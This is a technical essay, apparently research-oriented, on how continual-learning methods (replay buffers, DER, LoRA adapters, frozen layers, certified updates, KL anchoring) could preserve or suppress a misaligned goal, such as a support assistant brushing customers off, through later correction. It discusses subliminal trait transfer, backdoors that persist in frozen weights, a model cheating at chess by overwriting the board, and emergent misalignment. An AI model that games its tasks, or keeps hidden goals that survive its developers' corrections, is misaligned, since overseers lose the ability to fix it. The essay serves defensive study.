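Take the simplest buffer, in which people wrote all the answers, and consider only tickets about billing disputes. Let $b$ be the share of brush-offs among the buffer's answers to such tickets and $c$ the share among the new training answers. If the model has enough capacity and cannot tell old tickets from new ones, the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest when it brushes customers off with probability

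$$p^* = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\, b$$

Suppose the stored answers contain the goal, perhaps because the developer copied them from company staff who used to brush people off. If the correction consists entirely of good replies, then $c = 0$ and $p^* = \alpha b$. With a quarter replay and brush-offs in 40% of the stored answers, the model would still brush off one customer in ten, however long it trained. To lower that rate, the developer would have to give the correction more weight or clean the buffer.

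If the buffer predates the goal and its answers are all helpful, then $b = 0$ and replay works against the goal. Interleaving safety examples to prevent emergent misalignment relies on the same effect. But the effect is small at ordinary replay rates. If 40% of the new answers are brush-offs and a quarter of the training examples are replayed, the model's brush-off rate falls to 30%.

In the remaining case, the buffer contains no billing disputes, so the goal is dormant on its inputs. The replay term is then equally low with or without the goal, and the formula for $p^*$ no longer applies. Replay helps preserve the goal only if removing the goal would also make the model worse at reproducing the stored answers on other subjects.

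### Stored probabilities

Dark experience replay (DER) trains the current model to reproduce the raw output scores $z$ stored with each example:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in M}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - z\big\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ are the current model's scores. The scores determine the probability of every possible answer, so they record much more than the one answer the model happened to give. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced the method for image classifiers. It did far better there than two methods that penalise changes to weights, one of them a version of EWC. They suggest that importance estimates made during early tasks become unreliable later.

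The extra information can help preserve a goal. Suppose that by late August the assistant would brush off a certain customer with probability 0.3, but this time it happens to reply helpfully. A text buffer stores the helpful reply, and training on it lowers the chance of a brush-off. DER also stores the 0.3 and trains the model back towards it. If the developer then deletes every visible brush-off, the tendency is gone from the text buffer, but the DER buffer still stores the 0.3 alongside the helpful reply.

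When the scores were saved also matters. Buzzega and colleagues save them as each example passes through training, so the scores come from many successive versions of the model. In a deployed model, some of those versions would date from before the model acquired the misaligned goal and some from after. Alssum and colleagues instead took every score from the safety-trained model before fine-tuning began.

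Buzzega and colleagues noticed a related weakness. After a sudden change in the data, the buffer can store scores heavily biased by earlier training. Their remedy, DER++, adds a second term that trains on the correct labels of the buffered examples. For the customer above, with "help" as the label and equal weight on both terms, DER++ would halve the tendency to 0.15 under the probability version of the loss, provided that someone other than the drifted model supplied the label.

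### Answers the model wrote itself

A developer who no longer has the original training data can let the model produce its own. A saved copy of the model answers a set of prompts, or generates the prompts too, and the developer mixes the results into later training. Cho and colleagues used this kind of replay.

$b$ now depends on the date of the saved copy. A May copy generates helpful answers to billing disputes, while a September copy generates brush-offs about as often as the assistant did then. The developer may not notice any difference between the two sets, since the September copy is just as fluent and would probably score better on recent products.

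### A buffer that fills with its own logs

Many developers would start with good human answers, then top the buffer up with logs of the deployed assistant's replies. An invented example shows how quickly the contents can turn over. On 1 May, all 1,000 slots in the buffer hold human-written answers. Each week, the developer considers adding 50 new logs. The logs are fine for the first 13 weeks, but from August on, 40% of them are brush-offs.

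Under random overwriting, 95% of the remaining originals survive each week, so after $n$ weeks $1000 \times 0.95^n$ of them are left. The other two rules give different mixtures:

| Rule | Originals, week 26 | Brush-offs, week 26 | Originals, week 52 | Brush-offs, week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 0 | 260 | 0 | 400 |
| Random overwriting | 264 | 195 | 69 | 346 |
| Reservoir sampling | 435 | 113 | 278 | 217 |

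Nobody decided to store the goal in any of these cases. The buffer trained the model against brush-offs in May, but by the end of October, under random overwriting, about a fifth of it trains the model to give them. The real figures could be worse, because the example holds brush-offs at 40% of the logs, and replaying them would tend to raise that share.

Reservoir sampling looks safest before the developer corrects the goal because it admits the fewest bad examples, but it is also the slowest to remove them afterward. Suppose the correction works completely in week 26, every later log is clean, and the developer doesn't purge the buffer. By week 52, the buffer still holds 72 brush-offs under reservoir sampling, compared with 51 under random overwriting and none under first in, first out.

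Abbes and colleagues explain how developers usually choose between these rules. In reinforcement learning, where an agent's own behaviour produces its data, developers tend to use first in, first out because they assume that data from an old version of the agent are outdated. In supervised learning, they tend to use reservoir sampling because they assume that the model doesn't influence what data arrive. A deployed assistant that trains on its own logs breaks the second assumption, and its old data may also be better than its new data.

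The developer could avoid the problem by keeping the May examples in a separate store that logs can never overwrite. This would preserve the assistant's opposition to brush-offs, but it would also keep training the assistant on May's prices and products, whereas a buffer that takes in logs updates its reference examples a little every week.

### Refusal under replay

Alssum and colleagues provide the best evidence on how replay affects a disposition that new training opposes. They first trained base models to refuse, using 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on school mathematics, on judging whether film reviews were positive, or on writing Python. The table shows the percentage of harmful test prompts that Llama 2 complied with after fine-tuning. "Poisoned" marks a harder test in which one in ten fine-tuning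 examples was harmful.

| Method | Mathematics, clean | Mathematics, poisoned | Film reviews, poisoned | Python, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

A-GEM uses the stored refusals only to correct updates that would make the model worse at them. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in the model's internal state on the new data and stores no examples. Lisa, an existing defence, uses safety data during fine-tuning, as DER does.

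DER doesn't have the lowest figure in every column, but it held up best as the share of harmful examples in the mathematics data grew. With DER, the model complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts when 20% of the examples were harmful, and with 4.8% when 30% were. With Lisa, it complied with 7.1% at the 30% level. With Learning without Forgetting, it complied with 55.6% at the 20% level. That method's figures at 10% are the same, or nearly the same, as its figures on clean data, which is odd given how badly it fails at 20%, so its row in the table probably deserves less weight than the others.

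Preserving refusal with DER only slightly reduced mathematics performance. In the poisoned runs, the model solved 20.8% of problems with DER, against 22.4% after plain fine-tuning. DER also reduced compliance with harmful prompts in two other models trained on mathematics, from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% in the smaller Gemma. Llama 2 complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts even when the buffer held 50 refusals instead of 250, alongside 5,000 fine-tuning examples.

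This experiment makes the risk that 50 stored brush-offs could preserve a goal through a correction look greater than it is. The buffer contained only safety examples, so the whole replay term went toward preserving the refusals, whereas brush-offs in a real buffer would share that term with thousands of other examples. The opposing examples also never made up more than 30% of the new data, while a developer correcting a known goal could devote a whole training run to it. Nobody seems to have measured how well DER preserves old behavior when all the new data opposes it.

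DER and A-GEM preserved refusal about equally well on clean data, but when the new data opposed refusal, it weakened several times as much with A-GEM. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to a known difficulty such methods have with conflicting objectives. This is a fault if the stored disposition is refusal, but it could be a reason to prefer A-GEM if a developer suspects that the buffer contains something unwanted, at least while they are correcting the model.

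### Traits that the text doesn't show

The obvious precaution is to search the buffer for brush-offs and delete them. This should work as well as the search does when humans wrote the answers, but there is evidence that it may fail for model-written answers even if the search finds every brush-off.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait. They named this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They told a "teacher" model to love owls, cats or some other animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When they asked the student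 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, it often named the teacher's.

The effect varies a lot between models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability that a student would name the teacher's animal. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, it rose by 9.1 percentage points on average during training, but didn't rise for a student trained on neutral numbers. It rose by 0.8 points in a Llama model and didn't rise in the smallest Qwen model.

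A favourite animal is a weak stand-in for a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this kind can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that just brings up the concept of an owl more easily. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to misbehaviour. They used a game in which a model plays chess against a program so strong that the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They altered a teacher's internal activations until it cheated in almost every game, and had it produce 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of harmless teachers. This is still one behaviour in one game, but it takes many steps to carry out, and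 the number sequences contained nothing about chess.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Self-generated replay has the arrangement in which subliminal learning works best, because teacher and student are versions of the same model. A short calculation with DER's loss shows what this could do to a correction. Let the copy that filled the buffer have weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and suppose corrective training has since moved the model by a small amount $c$, to $\theta_{\text{old}} + c$. On a stored input $x$ the model's scores have then changed by about $Jc$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent on the replay term moves the weights by $-\eta J^\top J c$, with $\eta > 0$ for the size of the step. The part of this movement that lies along the correction is

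$$c \cdot (-\eta J^\top J c) = -\eta\,\|Jc\|^2 \le 0$$

Replay therefore either pulls the model back along the correction or has no effect in that direction. This is true whatever $x$ is about, so an error log could pull the model back as well as a billing dispute could. The pull is zero only if the correction hasn't changed the model's scores on $x$ at all, which again depends on overlap.

The calculation requires both models to have nearly the same weights, so it doesn't cover a teacher with a different origin. In that case, the effect mostly disappears. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while a Nemotron student, from another developer's model family, went from 9.8% to 9.5%. Blank and colleagues explain this through the directions in which a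 trait shifts a model's activations. The instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector. Part of that vector's effect on the numbers is specific to the teacher's model, so a different model can't learn from it.

Having another company's model write the replay answers may not stop traits from passing to the model being trained. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions later work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Replay buffers are broad by design, unlike the extremely narrow number lists.

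Hidden transfer does not always occur. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights of three language models, rather than just small LoRA adapters, the students picked up no preference. They also picked up none under plain gradient descent, the kind of step used in the calculation above. The effect did appear with Adam, a more common algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. Some traits, such as a love of giraffes, did not transfer at all. Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights, so these results suggest hidden transfer would be a smaller worry for Cursor than for a developer who updates through adapters. However, the three models had only seven or eight billion weights, and the trait was a liking for animals.

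### Whether filtering is enough

Filtering a buffer of model-written answers is therefore worthwhile, but it can't guarantee that the buffer is clean. The risk also depends on whether the buffer stores only text or also the model's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass the ability to imitate a small random network from a teacher model to a student, using text from which they had removed every digit and every word about the task. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, while one trained on the text alone explained none. Both methods could pass on a planted behaviour, answering in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. Training on probabilities took 90,000 number sequences, after which the students answered in French 23.5% of the time. Training on text took 4.5 million, and the student's rate peaked at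 17.0%. None of these experiments involved a replay buffer, but DER stores logits, from which the probabilities are computed, so it would probably preserve a hidden trait more readily than a buffer of plain text.

A natural second check is to test the retrained model for the trait, but this can miss related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can gain traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they gain the teacher's own trait. A developer who tests only for brush-offs might miss a new reluctance to mention refunds, for example.

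Rewording is not a reliable fix either. Yanagisawa and colleagues replaced the prompts in their training data with paraphrases, and in many cases the student still picked up the trait. What worked better was a penalty on departing from the original model that starts strong and fades. They trained for three passes through the data and minimised

$$L(\theta; t) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{current})$$

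with $\lambda = 1$ during the first pass, followed by a steady decline to zero at the end of the third. On number lists, the average rise in the teacher's animal fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. On worked solutions to school mathematics, where the student was also supposed to learn something, it fell from 3.32 points to 0.85. The gain in mathematical accuracy hardly suffered on average (22.2 points instead of 23.0), although the Llama model gave up 7.3 points of its gain.

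The timing of the penalty made a considerable difference. In another experiment, the teacher solved the problems in French, and Yanagisawa and colleagues wanted the student to learn the mathematics but keep answering English questions in English. Without a penalty, the student gave 74.6% of its answers in French, averaged over the training run, and solved 59.1% of the problems. Applying the penalty only in the first pass reduced the French to 7.3% and left accuracy at 56.4%. Applying it only in the last pass gave 39.1% French and 42.0% accuracy. The 39.1% includes the two passes before the penalty began, so it may overstate how much French was left at the end. The drop in accuracy is more worrying for a developer who discovers a goal late, because the late penalty removed a good part of the skill along with the habit.

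Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment in this way and couldn't do so reliably, so their remedy has been shown to work only on the animal and French traits. It also requires a clean original, because the penalty keeps the student close to a model that never had the trait. In self-generated replay, the available model may be the September copy that wrote the answers, and a penalty for departing from that copy would protect the goal a second time. The developer would need a copy from before August and would have to know that the trouble started in August.

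## Parameter isolation: frozen weights and separate adapters

Parameter isolation freezes old weights. In the three-weight example for EWC, freezing a weight is equivalent to letting $F$ grow without limit, so that the resting place $F/(1+F)$ approaches the weight's old value of 1. Freezing the whole old model holds all three weights at 1, including the second, which supports only the goal and which EWC let fall to 0 because no protected skill depended on it. Unlike EWC and replay, freezing keeps everything the old weights encode, whether or not it overlaps with a protected skill.

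### Reserving weights with masks

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) gave each task its own share of the weights in a single network. They began with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set the smallest half of the weights in each layer to zero. This pruning lowers accuracy, so they retrained the remaining weights and then froze them. They then trained the zeroed weights on a second task, such as classifying bird species. The network used the frozen weights for this task too, but training didn't change them. Mallya and Lazebnik then pruned, retrained and froze the bird weights before moving on to a third task. For each task they stored a mask that records which weights to use. With the ImageNet mask applied, the network computes exactly what it did before it was trained on birds.

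Pruning raised the error on ImageNet from 28.42% to 29.33%, where it stayed through three more tasks. With Learning without Forgetting, it rose to 39.23%. But with pruning, each task leaves fewer free weights for later ones. Of about 134 million weights, 67 million were free after the first task, 50 million after the second and 37 million after the third. The error on recognising car models was 16.00% when that task came first after ImageNet and 19.91% when it came third.

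If the support assistant worked this way and its brush-offs depended on the first task's weights, later updates would leave the brush-offs intact whenever the model used the first task's mask. Later tasks also build on those weights, so the habit might carry over to them. Researchers have tested this possibility with learned bias in image classifiers. Pruning could remove the goal by accident, because it deletes small weights and the retraining that follows restores only behavior that its data calls for. A goal that depended on small weights and rarely came up in the data might not survive.

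The developer would have to train a correction as a new task with its own mask, and it would work only when the system selected that mask. Mallya and Lazebnik's network can't run two masks at once. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of learning systems for robots, lists the same two limitations for isolation in general: the system must select the correct parameters when it runs, and further training can't improve the frozen ones.

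### Adapters beside a frozen base

LoRA adapters leave the base model frozen and add a correction to some of its weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the adapted matrix as

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$W_0$ is the frozen matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ can be as low as one or two. $B$ starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, saving only $A$ and $B$ reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

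The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) credits LoRA with reducing forgetting by preserving the pretrained weights. The model's behaviour can still change, because the layer outputs $W_0x + BAx$ for an input $x$, and a large enough second term can override the first.

### A goal in the base and a goal in an adapter

Suppose that the assistant brushes the customer off with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and otherwise replies helpfully, where the score $z$ is the sum of a contribution from the base and one from the adapter. Detaching the adapter removes its contribution and leaves the base's unchanged. Real networks have many layers, so the contributions wouldn't simply add.

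Suppose first that the goal is in the base, where it contributes +2 on billing disputes, so the assistant brushes off 88% of customers. In October the developer trains an adapter against this, and it contributes −5. The total is now −3 and the rate falls to 5%, but the base still contributes +2. If the developer used only English tickets, the adapter might contribute just −1 on Portuguese ones, and the assistant would still brush off 73% of those customers. If someone detaches the adapter, or the system loads a different one for another product, the rate returns to 88% in both languages.

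The goal could instead be in an adapter. The base contributes −3, and an adapter trained on the August tickets adds +5, which again gives +2 and a rate of 88%. Detaching the adapter returns the assistant to exactly its earlier behaviour, with a rate of 5%. The developer also loses whatever else the adapter learned in August, such as the new price list, and has to weigh that loss when discarding an adapter as a correction. The developer could find out whether the goal is in the base or the adapter by running some billing disputes through the base alone.

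The second situation can turn into the first. Developers often merge an adapter by computing $W_0 + BA$ once and storing the result as the new base, which avoids extra computation when the model runs. The merged matrix contributes +2 on billing disputes, but the −3 and +5 that produced it can't be recovered from that matrix alone. The next round of training then freezes the merged matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$, but this requires a saved copy of the adapter. If a second adapter, $B_2A_2$, was trained on top of the first and then merged too, subtracting the first leaves $W_0 + B_2A_2$, a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

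Developers don't have to merge adapters. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of separate adapters from one base model. A developer who updates weekly could keep each week's adapter separate in a similar way, but would have to store them and decide which to apply.

### Planted behaviours in a frozen base

Experiments with planted behaviours show that a behaviour in the base model can persist when nobody trains against it. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a test on LLaMA in which a fixed sentence triggered the planted response. The trigger still worked 100% of the time after LoRA training on clean data, but only 14.19% of the time after full fine-tuning, which can overwrite the weights involved. These figures come from one setting, and how much full fine-tuning weakened the trigger varied with the model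 and the data.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, trace the difference mainly to the weakness of the adapter's update and not to its low rank. They multiply the update by a factor $s$ and prove, for a linear classifier, that the correct answer beats the planted one whenever

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the largest factors by which the base matrix and the adapter's update can stretch an input. $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the trigger pushes the base towards the planted answer. $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures how strongly the adapter favours the correct answer, minus how much the trigger can disturb it. If the base stretches inputs 20 times as much as the adapter and the two $\rho$ values are equal, any $s$ above 20 is enough. In the BERT and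 RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen measured, the adapter stretched inputs far less than the base did.

Luong and Chen's explanation for the weak adapters applies to deployed models too. A BERT model with a planted behaviour already scored 86% on the new task before any fine-tuning, so the adapter had little left to learn and stayed small. If a base model already answers tickets well, an adapter trained on tickets would likewise have little to learn and might not grow large enough to override the base's existing behaviour. Luong and Chen's remedy hides random parts of the base during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task, and scales the adapter up afterwards. This made the triggers work much less often. Luong and Chen call the behaviour "forgotten" once the model outputs the correct answer, but the weights that produced the behaviour haven't changed. Clean training also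 doesn't train against the trigger directly, so a developer who knows about a goal and trains an adapter against it should do better.

### Frozen layers and forgetting that is only apparent

A developer can also freeze whole layers and keep training the others. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) arrived at this method in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* after asking whether a model that fails at an old task has really lost the relevant knowledge.

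Zheng and colleagues invented biographies for 200,000 people and trained a small language model on half of them, then on answering questions about those same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then took copies of the model saved throughout this training, retrained each one briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves didn't overlap, so the retraining couldn't supply the answers. Even the copy saved at the end of the new task recovered to 96% accuracy. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the old questions, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

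The safety experiment shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples of it taking on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" reduced the share of harmful prompts it refused from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model brought the share back to about 99%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the biographies, because ten refusals might teach a capable model to refuse even if nothing of the old training remained.

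Weight updates during the first 150 steps suggested that the bottom layers, which process the text first, mattered most for this loss. Freezing seven of them and stopping early raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, with almost no loss on the new ones. At a setting that left the new task equally intact, EWC managed 13%. Replaying a fifth of the old data did much better than either, at 77%. Zheng and colleagues also tried freezing on larger models:

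| Test | No freezing | Bottom 3 layers frozen | Bottom 6 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts complied with after the ten "obedient agent" examples | 99.80% | 79.61% | 1.15% |
| Average score after learning eight varied tasks in turn | 47.38 | 53.20 | 51.91 |
| Accuracy on ten batches of edited facts | 62.47% | 53.75% | 51.49% |

Freezing helped when the task relied mostly on abilities the model already had, but it hurt when the model had to learn new facts. Zheng and colleagues say they don't offer the safety result as a defence against jailbreaks, but it bears on whether freezing could block corrections. Ten examples that completely reversed the model's behaviour without freezing had almost no effect once six layers were frozen. If the original behaviour had been unwanted and the ten examples had been a quick attempt to correct it, the attempt would have failed. Longer training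 might still correct it through the layers that remain trainable.

The biographies also suggest that a model may still have a goal that no longer shows in its behaviour, a problem that isn't limited to parameter isolation. If the base is frozen, the goal is certainly still there, because the base weights haven't changed. After ordinary training, it may or may not be, and testing the model's current behaviour can't settle the question.

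Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented facts, then only on new facts, whose answers resembled those of one old set. Recall of the other old set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, then slowly declined. They attribute the collapse to a shift that moves the model's representations of all the facts in one direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so undoing the shift makes them readable again. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do lasting damage. When the new answers resembled both old sets, they saw only the slow decline.

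Facts are only a rough proxy for goals. But if goals behave at all similarly, a short correction could suppress the brush-offs without removing them, and they could return during ordinary weekly updates even if nothing rewards them. Some forgetting is real, though, so a developer shouldn't assume that every suppressed goal survives. To check, the developer could adapt the biography test by training a throwaway copy of the corrected assistant on a few English brush-offs and seeing whether they reappear on Portuguese tickets. The May model, which never brushed anyone off, would get the same training for comparison. If the corrected copy picked up the habit faster or more widely than the May model, some of the habit probably survived the correction.

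### Updates with a guarantee

A developer can also let weights change within fixed limits, which is less strict than freezing them but firmer than penalising changes. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, a paper by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, does this with a method named CertAlign, which confines updates to a set of weight settings where any agent provably retains its behaviour on the source task, the one it learned first. The method was tested on Frozen Lake, a grid game about crossing ice without falling into holes, and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In both, only CertAlign preserved the source behaviour in practice and also proved that it would be preserved, and the agents could still learn something new.

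*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), by the same three researchers, describes a related method in more detail. The method starts from a list of forbidden moves, such as stepping into a hole. It gives each weight an interval around its old value (a frozen weight would have an interval of zero width) and makes the intervals as wide as possible while a calculation can still prove that every combination of weights inside them is safe. If three of the four moves in a position are safe, it is enough to prove that their combined probability is above 3/4. At least one safe move then has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, so an agent that always picks its most likely move picks a safe one. After each training step, the method moves any weight that has left its interval back to the edge.

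On a small Frozen Lake, all the methods learned a new layout of holes perfectly. Back on the original layout, agents avoided the holes in 10% of episodes after plain fine-tuning, 60% with EWC and 100% with SafeAdapt. On the largest lake tested, SafeAdapt learned the new layout slightly less well.

The two guarantees would have different effects on a misaligned goal. SafeAdapt certifies a written rule, and if the original agent breaks that rule, the method finds no certified region and stops. It neither protects nor checks habits outside the rule. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) presents a general framework that likewise preserves whatever behavioural specification the developer supplies. CertAlign's guarantee covers the source behaviour itself, whatever that was. If an agent had learned to exploit a flaw in Lunar Lander's scoring, CertAlign's updates would provably retain the exploit.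 If a developer could certify the support assistant's September replies to billing disputes, provably no permitted update could stop the brush-offs, and the developer would have to give up the certificate to correct them.

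## KL anchoring: tests on emergent misalignment

KL anchoring penalises a model when its output probabilities differ from those of a frozen reference model. In a simple case, a short formula gives how strongly this penalty protects a goal the reference has and how strongly it resists one the reference lacks. But experiments on emergent misalignment have used only reference models that were presumably well behaved.

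### The penalty and its optimum

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible outputs $z$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when $P$ gives high probability to outputs that are unlikely under $Q$. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, the developer adds $\lambda$ times this divergence to the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $r(x,y)$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$, meaning the model's probabilities over answers, that maximises

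$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained on reward alone may exploit errors in the reward. For example, a reward for closed tickets contains such an error if it also rewards brush-offs. Implementations often estimate the penalty at each generated token from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token.

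The best policy for a given prompt has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) states the same result but writes the penalty strength as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ there means a weak anchor.

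### Two actions

Suppose the support assistant can only help a customer or brush them off. Let $p$ be the probability of a brush-off at the optimum, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability in the reference, and $\Delta$ the reward for a brush-off minus the reward for helping. Dividing $\pi^*$ for one action by $\pi^*$ for the other gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

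If a September reference brushes off 20% of customers, reducing this to 1% requires the reward for helping to be $3.21\beta$ higher than the reward for a brush-off. If a May reference brushes off 0.1%, raising this to 20% requires the reward for a brush-off to be $5.52\beta$ higher than the reward for helping. The second figure is larger only because the distance in log-odds is larger. Going from 20% back down to 0.1% would also take $5.52\beta$, because the formula doesn't depend on which action is good, so the penalty resists both correction and corruption.

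The next table gives the optimal rate of brush-offs when the favoured action earns exactly 1 more than the other.

| $\beta$ | Reference at 20%, reward favours helping | Reference at 0.1%, reward favours brush-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.27% |
| 0.3 | 0.88% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 95.7% |

With $\beta = 1$, the goal could hardly form, but a developer who had anchored to a bad reference would still have 8.4% brush-offs after the correction. With $\beta = 0.1$, both the correction and the corruption would work almost perfectly. A more firmly established goal is harder to remove. Reducing brush-offs from 99% to 1% requires a gap of $9.19\beta$.

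In practice the developer has an advantage during a correction, because they can raise the reward for helping or lower $\beta$, whereas nobody was trying to strengthen the accidental reward for brush-offs in August. The resistance also doesn't build up over time as it can under EWC. The optimum depends on the reference and the reward but not on where training starts, so a hundred weekly updates with the same reward lead to the same optimum as one, unless the developer replaces the reference.

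The formula also implies that a correction can't remove a behaviour completely, because any answer with some probability in the reference keeps some probability at the optimum, as long as rewards are finite. Training may not even reach that optimum. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to finish the words "This man is a" without swearing. Standard reinforcement learning made swear words much rarer at first, then made little further progress. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because a model that rarely swears rarely produces an example for training to penalise. Their main test had no KL penalty, so an anchor that favoured swearing would have been an additional obstacle.

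For supervised training, the optimum depends on which way round the developer computes the divergence. If the reference comes first, as $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and brush-offs make up a share $c$ of the new answers, the best rate is

$$p = \frac{c + \lambda\, p_{\text{ref}}}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the same formula as for replay, with the reference model's own answers to the new prompts as the buffer. If the correction data contained no brush-offs ($c = 0$), $\lambda$ were 0.1, and the reference model brushed users off 20% of the time, the trained model would still do so 1.8% of the time.

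These calculations assume that the developer computes the penalty on prompts where brush-offs can occur. If the developer computes it only on error logs and Portuguese greetings, it affects billing disputes only through their overlap with those prompts, and researchers have to measure the size of that effect.

### Emergent misalignment under a clean reference

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in models they had fine-tuned on insecure code. Because the models behaved well before the fine-tuning, the effect stands in for a goal that forms after the developer saves the anchor.

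Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty and several other methods could prevent emergent misalignment. They used four datasets of 6,000 harmful examples each, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through 90% of a dataset. They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions and 30 held-out questions from the subject it had trained on. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

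Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the training examples themselves, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the original model as the reference. With adapters this needs no second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off restores the original. If an earlier adapter containing a misaligned goal had already been merged into the base model, switching off the newest adapter would leave that goal in the reference. They state that they presume their reference is aligned.

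In the table, each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions, then the percentage to questions on the training subject.

| Method | Legal | Medical | Security | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 1.90 | 0.08 / 2.96 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 | 4.01 / 51.60 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 0.38 / 25.69 |
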